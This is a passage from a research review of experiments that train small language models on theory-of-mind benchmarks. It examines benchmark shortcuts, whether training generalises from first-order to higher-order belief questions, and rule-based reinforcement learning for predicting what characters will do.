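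This is weak evidence that earlier abilities lead to a later one, because a model with half a billion parameters reached 86%. The smaller models also stopped reasoning at length. One with 1.5 billion parameters shortened its responses by 88% as its accuracy on Hi-ToM doubled. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on correct answers alone, with no reasoning, worked about as well as reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues conclude that models can pass these tests without tracking beliefs step by step.

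GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the four-belief questions rose from 30.5% to 77% when Lu and colleagues gave it the larger model's reasoning with the conclusion removed. So a model can give the same answers whether or not it works through the beliefs in between.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested whether such gains carry over to other material. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, using 900 examples from each. Training on FANToM raised the model's accuracy on that test's yes-or-no questions from 27% to 91.5%. But its score for listing which characters knew something in the same kind of conversation went from 43% to 41%. On OpenToM, a set of stories not used in any of the training, the trained models scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the original model.

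An ability to work out who knows what should have helped with both kinds of FANToM question. The model seems instead to have learned how to answer one kind of question about one kind of text. The training may never have required a prerequisite ability, so this result isn't evidence that the model lacked one.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found serious shortcuts in four of the eight collections of test questions they examined: ToMi, Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules for answering the questions, checked how often each rule was right, and looked for giveaways in the wording. Hi-ToM was the worst, since about 95% of its questions could be answered correctly by naming where the object was when one particular character left the scene.

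Sarangi and Salam trained only on collections from this group, so their title overstates their result. They showed that a small model didn't learn a general theory of mind from questions it could answer without one. Zhong and colleagues trained a model of the same size on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcuts, and it improved modestly on different material. Its accuracy rose from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM and from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a collection of conversations.

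Training on ExploreToM had the opposite effect in their experiment, lowering accuracy on Hi-ToM from 44% to 35%. Sarangi and Salam also found that accuracy fell, whereas Sclar and colleagues had seen it almost double. Sclar's group used a different model and nearly 90 times as many examples as Sarangi and Salam. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

### From one belief to two

First-order questions are about what someone believes, and second-order questions are about what someone thinks another person believes. Both require belief attribution, so they come later than the abilities covered in this report, but they allow a similar test of whether a later ability depends on an earlier one. If second-order reasoning means doing first-order reasoning twice, practice on first-order questions should help with second-order ones.

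Sarangi and Salam trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B on Hi-ToM questions of different orders, with 900 examples for each copy. Most of the rows below show the copies' accuracy, and the last row shows the accuracy a simple rule would achieve.

| Trained on | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 66% | 48% | 29% | 34% |
| First-order only | 75% | 57% | 38% | 28% |
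| Second-order only | 42% | 68% | 77% | 71% |
| Fourth-order only | 35% | 53% | 73% | 86% |
| First- and second-order | 76% | 76% | 69% | 63% |
| First- to third-order | 73% | 78% | 87% | 94% |
| Rule: where the object was when the first person left | at least 20% | at least 40% | at least 60% | at least 80% |

First-order training raised accuracy on second- and third-order questions by eight or nine points, as we would expect if the later abilities depend on the earlier ones. Sarangi and Salam emphasise that it lowered accuracy on fourth-order questions, and say that the training failed to generalise to higher orders. There appear to be about 120 questions at each order, so all of these changes could be due to chance.

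Replacing half of the second-order examples with first-order ones raised second-order accuracy from 68% to 76%, so the model did better on the later ability with half as much direct practice. This is only weak evidence for staged training, because the difference is small enough to be due to chance and the two kinds of question were mixed together rather than taught in sequence.

The results for the copy trained on fourth-order questions are much harder to reconcile with the idea that later abilities depend on earlier ones. It got 86% of those questions right but only 35% of the first-order ones, about half as many as the original model got right. A model that can work out what Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks should easily work out what Oliver thinks.

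The last row of the table suggests that this copy may have learned to answer with the object's location when the first person left the room. In a story where five characters leave one at a time, someone may move the object after each departure. The people named in a nested question can share only what happened while they were all there, so the correct answer is where the object was when the first of them left. If the question names four of the five at random, the first person to leave the room is among them 80% of the time. If it names only one, this falls to 20%. A model that always gave the object's location at the first departure would therefore do well on fourth-order questions and badly on first-order ones. It would also sometimes be right by luck because nobody had moved the object.

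That is only a guess about what the model learned, and the real stories are more complicated. But it shows how a model with neither ability can seem to gain the later one while losing the earlier one.

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on only the first-order questions in OpenToM, using reinforcement learning with written reasoning. Its accuracy on second-order questions rose from 46% to 74%. Training on the full set of questions raised accuracy to 88%, so first-order training alone produced about two-thirds of that gain. Fine-tuning on first-order answers without reasoning raised accuracy to only 65%.

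This is the best evidence here that practice at an earlier ability helps with a later one. It lacks the control described above, a copy of the model trained on unrelated questions about the same stories, so some of the gain may come from adapting to how OpenToM is written. The result also doesn't show whether second-order training would have helped just as much with first-order questions.

The trained model's remaining mistakes suggest that it still lacked a more basic ability, which is keeping track of the character or object a question is about. About half of its genuine errors came from losing track of this, for instance by answering a second-order question as if it were first-order. OLMo 2 13B also had trouble linking a mistake to the right character. More practice at keeping characters apart might help both models, and researchers could test this without asking about belief.

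### Teaching the links between the steps

A model could also have every ability it needs but fail to connect them. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) proposes this explanation for models that can say what someone believes but can't predict what that person will do. Training the earlier abilities again would do little good for such a model.

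In one example, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk while she is busy. Before predicting what Noor will do, the model has to write a short rule, such as "If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it." Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers that come with a rule. Unlike prompting methods that make a model list who perceived what, this training lets the model find a rule that leads to the right answer.

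Oh and colleagues compared several kinds of training on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. Average accuracy was 45.5% before training, 67% after reinforcement learning with free reasoning, and 74% after reinforcement learning with rules. Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the difference, at least on Hi-ToM, where the 7-billion-parameter model got only 46% right with shortened free reasoning, compared with 60% for the version that wrote rules.

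Fine-tuning the models to copy good rules and then give the answer scored 61%, compared with 67% for fine-tuning on answers alone. Apparently, a model could learn to write down the step between belief and action without using it.

There are several reasons for caution. The reward checked that a rule contained the word "if", but not that it was true or that the model had relied on it. When Oh and colleagues gave the rules to GPT-4o-mini, rules from the two smallest models made its answers worse, while rules from larger models usually improved them. The models were also trained and tested on questions from the same collections, two of which Zhong and colleagues had flagged as containing shortcuts. Every model trained in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, so much larger models may respond differently.

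The results don't yet show that the models could already work out what Noor saw and believed, and only failed to use her belief to predict her action. Researchers could test this by asking each model separately what Noor saw, what she believes and what she will do, before and after training. If only the last answer improved, the training had probably taught the model to predict her action from her belief. If the answers about what she saw improved too, the model had also been weak at an earlier step, and teaching that step first might have helped.
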